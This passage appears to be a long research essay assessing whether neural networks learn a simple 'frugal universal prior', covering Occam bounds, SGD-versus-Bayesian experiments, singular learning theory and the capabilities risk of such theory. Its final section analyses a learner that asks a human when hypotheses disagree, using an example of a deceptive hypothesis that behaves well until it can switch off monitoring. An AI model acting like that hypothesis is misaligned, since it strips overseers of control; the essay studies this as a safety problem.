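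This is good evidence that some common regularity exists, but weaker evidence that the regularity is simple to state, because a widespread property can still be complicated. It also supports some of the four conditions much better than others. The dialogue *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* proposes, with a lot of admitted hand-waving, that fitting a big function to data by gradient descent "maybe, sorta, kind of" approximates Solomonoff's method. But that method only makes predictions, while Kosoy's conjecture is about agents and so also requires that the hypotheses be feasible to plan with.

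### How a prior explains learning from few examples

A network with a billion weights can memorise an enormous amount of data, and it is a puzzle why it does well on examples it hasn't seen. Learning theory has a short answer for any learner that prefers simple hypotheses. Before seeing any data, fix a code that gives each hypothesis a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. Consider one hypothesis that gives wrong answers at a rate above $\varepsilon$. The chance that it nevertheless fits $n$ independent examples perfectly is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $2^L$ hypotheses of $L$ bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the data is below $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small number $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With confidence $1-d$, a hypothesis of $L$ bits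 that fits all $n$ examples has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/d)}{n}.$$

Because of the code's properties, the same formula covers hypotheses of all lengths at once. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is $(693+4.6)/100{,}000$, or about 0.7 per cent.

The derivation holds whatever the data are about, but it doesn't guarantee that a short hypothesis will fit them. If the 100,000 labels were coin flips, the chance that even one 1,000-bit hypothesis matched them all would be at most $2^{-99{,}000}$, so the learner would almost certainly find none and the bound would not apply. The full explanation therefore requires both a learner that prefers short hypotheses and a world in which short hypotheses are often right, and no theorem about learners can establish the second.

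The result also depends heavily on the code. If we describe a network using 16 bits for each of a billion weights, $L$ is 16 billion. With 100,000 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 110,000, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. To get back to 0.7 per cent, we would need about 1.6 trillion examples. Any account of this type must therefore use a code that describes trained networks in far fewer bits than a list of their weights would take. In the agenda's terms, the code is the prior, and a hypothesis with a code of $L$ bits has a weight of $2^{-L}$.

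Networks can have short codes. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, note that engineers can often compress trained networks far below the naive count. They also prove that transformers can be encoded so that, as they grow, the shortest joint description of the model and the data approaches the length that the best possible computer program would achieve, give or take a constant. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer, with the program stored in a trainable part of its input. A transformer running a short program therefore gets a short code, however many weights it has.

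Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds such short solutions. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They wrote a solution by hand, converted it into weights, and measured its description length at about 870 bits. It was right on every test string, including strings unlike those in the training data. They then trained the same type of network from random weights, with an objective that rewards short descriptions. This network also fitted the training data perfectly, but its description took about 2.8 million bits and it was right on only 60.4 per cent of the unfamiliar strings, where guessing would give about 50. Ordinary training did slightly worse, at 56.4 per cent.

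The architecture could represent the short solution, and that solution scored better on the objective, but gradient descent didn't find it. This counts against the simple idea that networks tend to learn whatever has the shortest program. It doesn't refute Kosoy, because one small task can't settle the matter and the frugal prior measures simplicity in its own language, which is not yet known. A feasible learner can't learn every short program, so the prior must exclude or penalise many of them, and parity may be one of those.

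The Occam bound also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, a limit that matters for safety. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives bounds that don't need this assumption. They apply to a Bayesian who starts with a prior over programs that run within fixed limits of time and memory. If one of those programs predicts well and can be described in 1,000 bits, the Bayesian's total loss, also measured in bits, will exceed that program's by at most 1,000, wherever the inputs come from. Over 100,000 predictions, this is an average of at most 0.01 bits per prediction. But the bound limits only the total, so all 1,000 bits of excess loss could still come just after the inputs change.

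Bushnaq then proves a similar bound for networks. This bound replaces the program's length with the share of all possible weight settings that compute nearly the same function, so a function that takes up one part in $2^{1000}$ of the space counts as 1,000 bits. The learner in the theorem updates a distribution over weights by Bayes' rule, and engineers don't train networks that way. The result therefore falls short of what the first strategy needs, though it looks close. We also don't know that functions with short programs take up large shares of the space. Bushnaq doubts that this holds for every architecture. He originally expected it to hold for any that can imitate a computer with limited time and memory, but found it harder than he thought to prove for transformers that write out their intermediate steps.

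### From prediction to planning

Most of the evidence so far concerns prediction, and a learner can predict an environment almost perfectly without being able to do anything useful in it. The locked terminal is an extreme case. While the agent types random passwords, a model that always predicts "wrong password" will be wrong about once in a million attempts, but it won't help the agent get in.

That agent lacks a piece of information, but planning can be infeasible even for an agent that knows everything about its environment. Suppose a screen shows the product of two very large primes and pays a reward to anyone who types in the two primes. The rule is short, and predicting how the screen will respond to an answer only requires multiplying and comparing, so a prior meant only for prediction can give this environment substantial weight. But nobody knows a feasible way to find the primes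 on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. If there is none, a frugal prior can't include this environment at all, because no feasible computation finds a good policy for it. The priors that explain prediction may therefore be richer than any frugal prior, and showing that networks learn one of them wouldn't establish Kosoy's conjecture.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies environments with hidden states, where each observation in principle identifies the state it came from but the agent has to learn how to read it. The paper proves this gap for one class of these environments, where exploring takes more computation than solving the matching prediction problem. It also shows that no efficient algorithm can learn to earn reward in such environments in general, even if calls to a solver for the prediction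 problem don't count toward its running time. The proofs assume, as is common in cryptography, that recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is infeasible.

Theorists constructed these environments to be difficult, and everyday life may be much easier. Trained agents evidently plan, often over many steps. But much of what they know comes from records of what people did, and those people had already done the exploration. A network that has read the password in somebody's notes doesn't have to guess it, so its success is little evidence about Kosoy's last condition, which concerns an agent that learns from the results of its own actions.

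### Choosing the prior after the fact

If we can choose the prior freely, we can find one that fits any learner. Suppose a network memorises the 100,000 coin flips from earlier, and we then design a code that names this network "1" and gives every other hypothesis a name beginning with 0. The network fits the data and has a one-bit description, so the Occam bound seems to guarantee an error rate below 0.006 per cent. But on new coin flips the network will be wrong half the time. The bound doesn't apply because we chose the code after seeing the labels, and its derivation requires a code fixed in advance.

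Few people would cheat so crudely, but it is easy to commit a milder version without noticing. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, which can be large because one of the languages might have the memorised table built in as a command. Theorists often treat the choice of language as harmless because the difference is bounded, but Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, and that real datasets are finite. They also point out that one can put any prior at all on the weights of a given architecture.

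A claim that networks learn a certain prior has content if its supporters state the prior briefly, without referring to the networks it is supposed to explain, and then use it to predict something they haven't yet seen, such as how many examples a new network will need for a new task. Kosoy's four conditions describe what the prior should achieve but don't specify it, so there is nothing definite to test until someone proposes a particular prior.

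### One prior or many

Neural networks may also share no single bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) finds that they have no inherent preference for simple functions. The level of complexity they favour depends on components such as the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, and one can build architectures that favour any level.

Which solution the network learns also depends on the optimiser. The earlier network with two weights could instead have one training example with inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 5. The slope of the error is always twice as steep for the first weight, so gradient descent from zero moves it twice as far and ends with weights of 2 and 1. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's steps by the typical size of its slopes, so here it moves both weights equally and ends with 5/3 for each. Both networks fit the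 example, but on new inputs of 0 and 1, the one trained with gradient descent outputs 1 and the one trained with Adam outputs about 1.67.

Even the order of the data can matter. A single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each target in turn ends at 1 if the targets are 0 and then 2, but at 0.5 if they are 2 and then 0. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent reaches the same conclusion in either order, so no prior can reproduce this dependence exactly. The effect may be slight with small steps and many passes through the data, but engineers often show a large model most of its data only once.

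How serious this problem is depends on the version of the conjecture. If the claim is that a network gives the same answers as a Bayesian with a certain prior, every change of optimiser requires a new prior. But Kosoy says only that deep learning algorithms are learning algorithms for the prior, and different algorithms can learn the same class. For example, a fixed test of each slot machine and the UCB rule make different choices, yet both have regret per round that goes to zero. The conjecture could therefore be true of many architectures and optimisers at once, but we would then learn less from it about any one of them.

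### Should alignment researchers work on this?

Kosoy doesn't make deep learning theory a priority because it already gets a lot of attention in mainstream academia and because a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI. She still thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed to contribute and have the discipline to keep dangerous results to themselves.

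The point about academia has remained true since 2023. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues use a prior over functions to predict what trained classifiers will learn. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) proves that adding layers to a certain kind of machine at first pushes its outputs towards the distribution that random programs would produce. Physicists and statisticians also work on singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the weights that fit the data. UK AISI's interest shows that the subject has reached safety research.

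But this work is mostly about predictors and classifiers. It bears on whether networks prefer simple hypotheses, and perhaps on how rich those hypotheses are. Golowich and colleagues give reason to think that answers about prediction won't settle whether a network's hypotheses are feasible to plan with, or whether it has low regret when it has to explore. An alignment researcher would probably add little by running one more experiment on simplicity. The agenda needs someone to connect the theory of networks to regret bounds for agents, and far fewer people are working on that.

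The Occam bound illustrates the worry about capabilities. If a developer who understood a network's prior could redesign the network so that the right hypothesis took 500 bits instead of 1,000, the network would need about half as many examples for the same guarantee. A theory that explains why networks learn from limited data could also help developers make them learn from less. Shaw and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, say they hope for better compression and generalisation. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, reports that the usual bias is close to optimal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, and that changing the activation function can adjust it.

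So far the practical gains look modest. Shaw and colleagues say that earlier methods based on description length haven't led directly to training penalties that reliably improve generalisation, though they did inspire LoRA, an efficient way of adapting large models. Their own objective ran into the failure on parity. Meanwhile, developers have improved networks enormously by trial and error, which suggests that the lack of a theory wasn't holding them back. This makes a small theoretical advance less worrying, but Kosoy is concerned about large ones, and the record of small advances is weak evidence about those.

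It is harder to see why the worry should count against this direction in particular. Someone who found the frugal universal prior by pure mathematics, without studying neural networks, would have a feasible algorithm that learns sophisticated models of the world and acts on them almost optimally. That algorithm would specify a very capable agent, and none of the four conditions concerns its goals. Kosoy acknowledges that the concern might apply to other parts of her agenda. Deep learning theory differs in how soon it could be used, since companies could apply a result about transformers to systems they are already training, whereas a new algorithm would first need years of engineering.

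Secrecy also weakens this strategy, because the point of a proof was to let other people check its assumptions. If a safety argument for a deployed network relied on a theory of the network's prior that only a few researchers had seen, regulators and rival laboratories would have to accept the crucial step without being able to check it.

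## Does the bias of trained networks have a short description?

In one sense, the bias of trained networks does have a short description. A few pages of code specify a network's architecture, the distribution of its starting weights and the way to train it. Together with the data, they determine how likely training is to produce each function. But this description doesn't help Kosoy's programme, because the only way to learn anything from it is to run the code. Her first strategy needs a description that shows which functions a network is more likely to learn before anyone trains it, and that is simple enough to use in proofs.

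The untrained network might provide a short description of the bias. For example, suppose a network has two weights, each drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and labels an input "plus" if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and "minus" otherwise. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can be labelled in eight ways, but random weights don't produce these labellings equally often. All three inputs are plus a quarter of the time, and all three are minus another quarter. Four mixed labellings have a probability of one eighth each. The last two never occur, because no weights can make the first two inputs plus and their sum minus, or the reverse. Nobody chose these probabilities, but they are a prior over functions.

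Now suppose that the only training example is (1, 0), labelled plus. A Bayesian discards the labellings that get it wrong and rescales the probabilities of the rest. That leaves plus-plus-plus with probability 1/2, and plus-minus-plus and plus-minus-minus with 1/4 each. Gradient descent stops at once if the random weights already fit. Otherwise it raises $w_1$ in small steps until the label changes, which leaves $w_1$ barely above zero. Averaged over both cases, its probabilities for the same three labellings are 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. So the Bayesian and gradient descent agree about the most likely function but not about the other two.

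### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with real networks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained a million copies from different random weights, stopping each once it labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each copy labelled 100 new images, and counted two copies as having learned the same function if they agreed on all 100.

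The outputs of a random network with infinitely wide layers have a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. For the Bayesian side, they used a formula to update this distribution on the training data, then drew a million labellings from the result.

There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, yet the two samples largely coincided. The 913 labellings that appeared in both accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of each sample, and their probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten. On average, the trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong and the Bayesian draws 1.61 per cent. Only about one labelling in $10^{25}$ has three errors or fewer, so both methods must be very strongly biased towards labellings that happen to be accurate.

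Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, and on film reviews, measurements of the ionosphere and pictures of clothing. They concluded that most of the preference is already present in the untrained network rather than produced by SGD.

The evidence for this is good but narrow. Every task had only two possible answers. The test sets had at most about 100 items, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks one has to train. The networks were wide, and in wide networks with standard settings the weights below the last layer stay close to their starting values. This made a match with the untrained network more likely here than elsewhere. Even so, 2.3 per cent of the trained networks learned labellings that never appeared in a million Bayesian draws.

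### Zipf's law

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, reports a regularity in the priors themselves. The method was to fix 20 or 100 inputs, draw 100 million random settings of the weights, and rank the resulting labellings from most to least frequent. Apart from the first few, the probability of a labelling was close to inversely proportional to its rank:

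$$P(f)\approx\frac{C}{\operatorname{rank}(f)}.$$

This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in many languages. It held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks (a type designed for images), transformers and several other learners.

To see how much the exact form matters, suppose that probability falls as $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$ and that there are $2^{100}$ functions. With $\alpha=1$, the top thousand functions together have about 11 per cent of the probability. With $\alpha=0.9$ they have 0.1 per cent, and with $\alpha=1.1$, 53 per cent.

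Mingard and co-authors prove that 1 is a critical value for Bayesian learners. Suppose that a learner sees correct labels for a fraction $q$ of all the inputs. Suppose also that its prior is as helpful as it could be for a given $\alpha$, ranking functions by how closely they resemble the true one. If $\alpha$ is below 1 and the number of inputs is large, the error rate on the remaining inputs is still at least the $\varepsilon$ that solves

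$$\frac{\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)}{\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{(1-q)\,\varepsilon}-1\right)}=\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the learner gets at least 29 per cent of the unseen inputs wrong after seeing half of all inputs, and at least 8.5 per cent after seeing nine tenths. The functions that fit the training data but are wrong on other inputs vastly outnumber the true one, so a flat prior gives them too much total weight. When $\alpha$ is 1 or more, this lower bound is zero. But with $\alpha$ above 1, a learner that allows for some wrong labels would underfit exponentially many functions.

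The theory also predicts that networks with flatter priors will do worse, and Mingard tested this using very large starting weights. Such weights flatten a deep network's prior and make its outputs chaotic, so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Networks trained on handwritten digits did worse as their priors got flatter.

A single short formula, Zipf's law, fits the priors of many architectures, which is encouraging for the first strategy. However, the law specifies only how a function's probability falls with its rank, not which functions have which ranks. Mingard found that different architectures rank the functions differently, and described a prior that obeys the law but ignores the structure of the inputs. Solomonoff's prior, which is uncomputable, also obeys it up to slowly varying factors. Zipf's law can therefore rule out candidates for the frugal universal prior, but it can't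 identify the right one.

For one toy network, the thesis also describes the ranking. The network takes strings of bits as input, and its architecture corresponds to a standard form of logical formula, in which clauses are joined by "or" and the conditions within each clause are joined by "and". The network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas of this type. Training that penalises large weights strengthens this bias.

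This is a short description of a bias in the sense the strategy needs, and it may help explain why the transformer that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity failed. Parity has a short program, but a formula of this type for the parity of ten bits needs 512 clauses, one for each string with an odd number of 1s. A learner that measures simplicity by the length of such formulas would have trouble learning parity. But transformers are very different from the toy network and may fail on parity for another reason.

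### Where the Bayesian picture fails

A network's last layer takes weighted sums of the quantities that the earlier layers compute, which researchers call features. If training changes only the last layer, the network can use only the features that the earlier layers' random weights produce. In one of the thesis's experiments with handwritten digits, a network with frozen features needed about 1,000 of them to fit the training data, but 20 were enough when training could change the features.

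The match with Bayesian inference weakens when networks learn features. In a thesis, Mingard compared a small convolutional network with its Bayesian counterpart on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their overall scores were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, but they got different pictures wrong. Draws from the Bayesian network misclassified two of the pictures about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the trained networks. Mingard concludes that the untrained network's prior is not enough to explain generalisation.

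Another of its experiments shows that "SGD is Bayesian" can mean more than one thing. For the most chaotic of the networks, a single Bayesian draw misclassified 41 per cent of the digits on average, while a trained network misclassified 9.8 per cent. A majority vote among many Bayesian draws would have misclassified only about 10 per cent, so in this case training behaved like the average of many draws rather than a single random one.

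Theorists can write down an exact prior for some infinitely wide networks, but those networks don't learn features. The post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that whether a network learns features depends on how one takes the limit. If each of $N$ units contributes to the output in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, the weights move by only about $1/\sqrt N$ during training. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, and it vanishes as the network grows, so the features stay fixed. If each unit instead contributes in proportion to $1/N$, the movement doesn't vanish and the network learns features. This second limit is closer to practice, but the prior of the untrained network no longer determines what training will find.

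### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory approaches the bias through the geometry of the weights. For example, a network might have a single weight $w$ and multiply its input by $w^2$, with the input always equal to 1. If the correct output is 0, the squared error is $w^4$. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is $(w^2-1)^2$, which is zero at both $w=1$ and $w=-1$.

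A wider range of weights fits an output of 0 than an output of 1. For an output of 0, every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps the squared error below 0.0001, a range of length 0.2. For an output of 1, only weights within about 0.005 of 1 or −1 do, for a total length of about 0.02. If we tighten the limit to $10^{-8}$, the lengths shrink to 0.02 and 0.0002, so the first region is a hundred times as large as the second instead of ten times.

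In general, the volume of the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum shrinks roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. In the example, it is 1/4 for an output of 0 and 1/2 for an output of 1. An ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters has a coefficient of $d/2$. Neural networks can have much smaller ones, because many different settings of their weights compute the same function or nearly the same one.

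A Bayesian who has seen $n$ examples multiplies the prior weight of each setting by $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss per example. This all but eliminates settings whose loss is above the minimum by much more than $1/n$, so the surviving part of a region has a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The total posterior weight of the region is then roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and the Bayesian favours the region with the smallest value of

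$$nL+\lambda\ln n.$$

Suppose region A has a learning coefficient of 5 and region B has one of 50, but B's loss is 0.01 lower per example. After 10,000 examples, B is ahead by 100 on fit and behind by about 414 on volume, so nearly all the posterior weight is in A. After 100,000 examples, B is ahead by 1,000 on fit and behind by only 518 on volume. The posterior switches from A to B after just under 50,000 examples. A Bayesian network can therefore move abruptly from a simple solution to a more complicated one once it has enough data.

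Watanabe also proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's expected excess loss on a new example is about $\lambda/n$ when $n$ is large. An ordinary model with a billion parameters has a learning coefficient of 500 million, which makes this estimate useless for 100,000 examples. With the same number of examples, a network of the same size with a coefficient of 1,000 would have an expected excess loss of about 0.01. As with the Occam bound, the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data the learner needs.

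These theorems are about the Bayesian posterior and don't cover SGD. For SGD there are only observations, such as the match that Mingard and colleagues found and many reports that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat region of the loss. Other researchers dispute the link between flatness and generalisation. In the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a defender of singular learning theory agreed that the theory doesn't explain why SGD generalises, but expected future work to show that the posterior weight of different regions largely determines where SGD goes.

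Others in the discussion doubted that the theory explains even Bayesian networks. One pointed out that it shows their priors strongly favour some solutions, but not why those solutions should be good. In the example with one weight, the network favours an output of 0, which helps only if the truth is close to 0. Another commenter argued that the formula is reliable only when there are a lot of data, while many networks have more weights than training examples. They guessed that networks already generalise well when there are too few data for the terms in the formula to be the largest ones. The defender cited examples from Watanabe's textbooks, replying that approximations of this sort often work at moderate $n$ and that only experiments can settle whether they do. That is a fair reply, but textbook examples can't settle a doubt that is specifically about large networks.

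Singular learning theory also doesn't yet provide the description that the first strategy needs. Its learning coefficient measures how much a network favours a solution, but theorists have to work it out separately for each solution and architecture, and have done so mainly for simple networks. Kosoy needs a rule that predicts those measurements.

### Soft preferences

There may be less to explain than all this suggests. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that soft preferences for simple solutions account for the apparent puzzles of deep learning. For example, a polynomial with five coefficients can pass through any five points at different horizontal positions, so it can fit noise exactly. Allowing only straight lines prevents this, but fails if the true relationship is curved. A softer remedy is to allow all five coefficients but penalise their use, more heavily for higher powers. The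 learner then returns a curve very close to a straight line if the points lie on one, but still bends the curve to fit points scattered at random.

A learner of this kind can memorise random data and still generalise from regular data. Extra coefficients do little harm because it uses them heavily only when a simpler curve won't fit. So neural networks' ability to memorise random labels is no reason to expect them to generalise badly on real ones.

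This seems right as an explanation of how very flexible models can generalise. But whoever set up the polynomial wrote down a penalty for each coefficient, and nobody has a similar list of penalties for neural networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that an implicit bias towards simple functions is an important part of the answer, citing Wilson. They add that theorists still have to specify how real networks implement the bias, and doubt that anyone can do so without studying training.

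### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They expect it to resemble physics, with solvable toy models, useful limiting cases and simple laws about aggregate quantities.

One of their examples concerns step size in gradient descent. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $c$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta c$. If $\eta$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 30, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If $c$ is 50, the factor is −1.5, and each step takes the weight further away. The boundary is at $c=2/\eta$, or 40. When researchers train real networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpest curvature typically rises until it is close to $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising,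 but not why it rises.

Another example already has practical uses. The best step size for training usually changes with the width of the network. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks that learn features and found a way to scale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly the same as width changes. Engineers can therefore tune a small network with little compute and use the result for a large one. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* describes this as perhaps the clearest success of modern deep learning theory, though its author agrees with a commenter that it has little to do with safety.

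Neither result identifies the functions that networks favour. A mature learning mechanics might not do so either, since its supporters mainly want accurate predictions of average behaviour and care less about rigorous worst-case bounds. It could therefore achieve what they want without producing the regret bounds that Kosoy wants, much as a theory of gases can predict pressure accurately without constraining how any one molecule moves.

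Simon and colleagues list ten open questions, one of which is whether deep learning minimises some precise measure of complexity among the functions with low loss. If theorists found such a measure $k(f)$, they could propose a prior that weights each function in proportion to $2^{-k(f)}$ and check whether it meets Kosoy's conditions. So far, researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in very specific settings. Simon and colleagues don't know whether the right measure is program length, circuit size, weight size or something else.

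### The case against a compact description

A sceptic could say that researchers only hope a short description exists. A network's bias may depend on its architecture, optimiser and data in so many ways that no summary is much shorter than the training code and the dataset. "Simple" may just mean whatever is easy for networks to learn. And if a compact explanation did exist, the bounds that theorists derive from it should predict how well networks perform, but for decades most of those bounds have predicted nothing.

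The evidence on the first complaint is mixed. Architectures that look very different often behave alike. Simon and colleagues describe two image generators, one built on transformers and the other on convolutional networks, that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This would be surprising if every architecture had its own complicated bias. But Mingard found that architectures rank functions differently, and Simon and colleagues expect the explanation to depend critically on properties of natural data. Architectures probably share a preference, with many local variations. That would suffice for Kosoy's conjecture if the shared preference were strong enough to give good regret bounds, but nobody has shown that it is.

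How a trained language model handles a new task also depends on what it has retained from its training text, so the prior it effectively brings to that task may have no short description. This isn't an objection to Kosoy's conjecture, which is about the bias a network starts with. But safety researchers who want to predict what a trained model will learn next would need to know about both the initial bias and this later prior.

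The charge of circularity is too strong, because researchers have tested measures of complexity defined independently of what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity as the fraction of inputs with a differently labelled point nearby. Labellings with low scores tended to have a higher Bayesian probability and fewer errors. But earlier work suggests that any reasonable stand-in for program length correlates with the prior in much the same way, so this correlation is only weak evidence for one measure over another.

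A better test would use functions on which the measures disagree. Parity, for example, has a short program and a small circuit (for ten bits, nine gates that each compare two bits are enough) but needs a long list of clauses. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* thought that circuit size was the right notion of simplicity for networks. Trained networks have difficulty with parity, which counts against that view unless their priors do favour parity and gradient descent fails to find it.

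The complaint about bounds is the best supported of the three. In 2016 researchers showed that networks can fit images from CIFAR-10 perfectly even when the labels are assigned at random. There are ten classes, so such a network gets about 90 per cent of new images wrong. Any valid bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also cover this case, so it can't guarantee an error rate below 90 per cent for any network that fits its training data. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* still describes results like this as damning for the older approaches, though it expresses more optimism than before about other parts of the field.

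Bounds that depend on a prior, such as the Occam bound, can avoid the problem. Mingard reports that such bounds agree closely with the measured error for small networks on strings of bits, where the prior can be estimated. The agreement is less impressive for handwritten digits, because Mingard could not measure how highly the prior ranked the true function and instead estimated the rank by assuming that the bound was exact for one setting of the starting weights. Bounds based on a prior can therefore be informative, but they have passed a real test only on problems small enough for researchers to estimate the prior.

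### Kosoy's forecast

In the early 2020s, Kosoy wrote that theorists had made considerable progress on deep learning and that the problem didn't seem intractable. She thought a "pretty good theory" would more likely than not exist within a decade.

In 2026 the forecast still looks possible, depending on what counts as pretty good. Simon and colleagues, who are among the field's optimists, write that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning, and that no framework can reliably predict how fast a network's loss will fall as it gets more data. They expect theorists to be able to answer their ten open questions in the next decade, which would be somewhat later than Kosoy's date. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls an explanation of why networks generalise and which features they learn "far from established". AI systems that help with the mathematics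 could speed up progress, and Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with such systems.

If Kosoy meant a theory that explains many regularities of training and helps engineers choose their settings, the field may well develop one eventually. The first strategy requires more than that, and apart from one mention of reinforcement learning, the ten questions don't address agents.

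## Would an explanation carry Bayesian safety results over to trained networks?

If theorists found a short description of the bias and could state the prior that networks learn with, safety researchers would want to know which theorems about Bayesian learners they could apply to networks. A good test is the theorem that Michael Cohen presented in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) as a way to limit the damage from a model with its own goals that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy argued with Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment", about whether the theorem could ever apply to networks trained by SGD.

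### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that has to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts. In each round, the learner either picks an action itself or asks the demonstrator to pick one. It has a countable class of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

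The learner ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. It keeps a hypothesis in its top set if that weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of the hypothesis and everything ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose the top set has two hypotheses, one giving "left" 70 per cent and "right" 30 per cent, and the other giving each 50 per cent. The learner goes left 50 per cent of the time, goes right 30 per cent, and asks the demonstrator 20 per cent.

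As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the learner is never more likely to pick a given action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it, so it never picks an action that the demonstrator would never take.

The theorem assumes realizability, here meaning that the demonstrator's real policy is in the class and has some prior weight $w$. The probability that it stays in the top set forever is then at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

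$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\right]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

So the learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if the truth stays in the top set, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge. This requires the world to react to an action in the same way whoever picked it.

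In the paper's toy example, the learner takes over restaurant recommendations at a travel agency whose clients leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. The example has 531,441 hypotheses and 32,768 rounds. Over 20 runs, the learner asked an average of about 487 times and no client left. Only three eighths of the rounds called for a recommendation, so it asked in about 4 per cent of those rounds.

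The proven ceiling is far looser, at about $2\times10^{50}$ for this example with equal prior weights, although the sum of cubes can't exceed 32,768 in that many rounds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak. They add that designers would have to estimate $w$ to set $\alpha$ well below it, and that realizability is often infeasible.

### A deceptive and a faithful hypothesis

Suppose two hypotheses fit all the data so far. The faithful one has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and always predicts what the human would do. The deceptive one has a prior weight of $2^{-95}$ and makes the same predictions until there is a chance to switch off the company's monitoring, and then predicts that the human would take it. Both fit the data equally well, so the odds stay at 32 to 1 in favour of the deceptive hypothesis. If the data have ruled out everything else, it has 97 per cent of the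 posterior weight and the faithful one 3 per cent.

A learner that acts on the most probable hypothesis, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, will switch off the monitoring. Cohen's learner with $\alpha$ at 1 per cent keeps both hypotheses in its top set. When it has the chance to switch off the monitoring, one hypothesis assigns zero probability to doing so and the other assigns zero to leaving it on. The learner therefore has to ask the human, whose answer refutes the deceptive hypothesis.

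One question is enough here, but the theorem guarantees much less. With a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, $\alpha/w$ is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the posterior after a period of pure observation as the new prior. That makes $w$ about 3 per cent and, with the same $\alpha$, guarantees a 67 per cent chance that the truth stays in the top set. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.03 per cent, and the ceiling on the sum of cubes would then be about 60 trillion.

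The example also depends on the gap between the two weights being small. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the faithful hypothesis stays in the top set only if it is at most six bits longer than the deceptive one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Cohen's post, wouldn't be surprised by a gap of 100 bits between models a trillion bits long. The faithful hypothesis would then have less than $10^{-30}$ of the weight.

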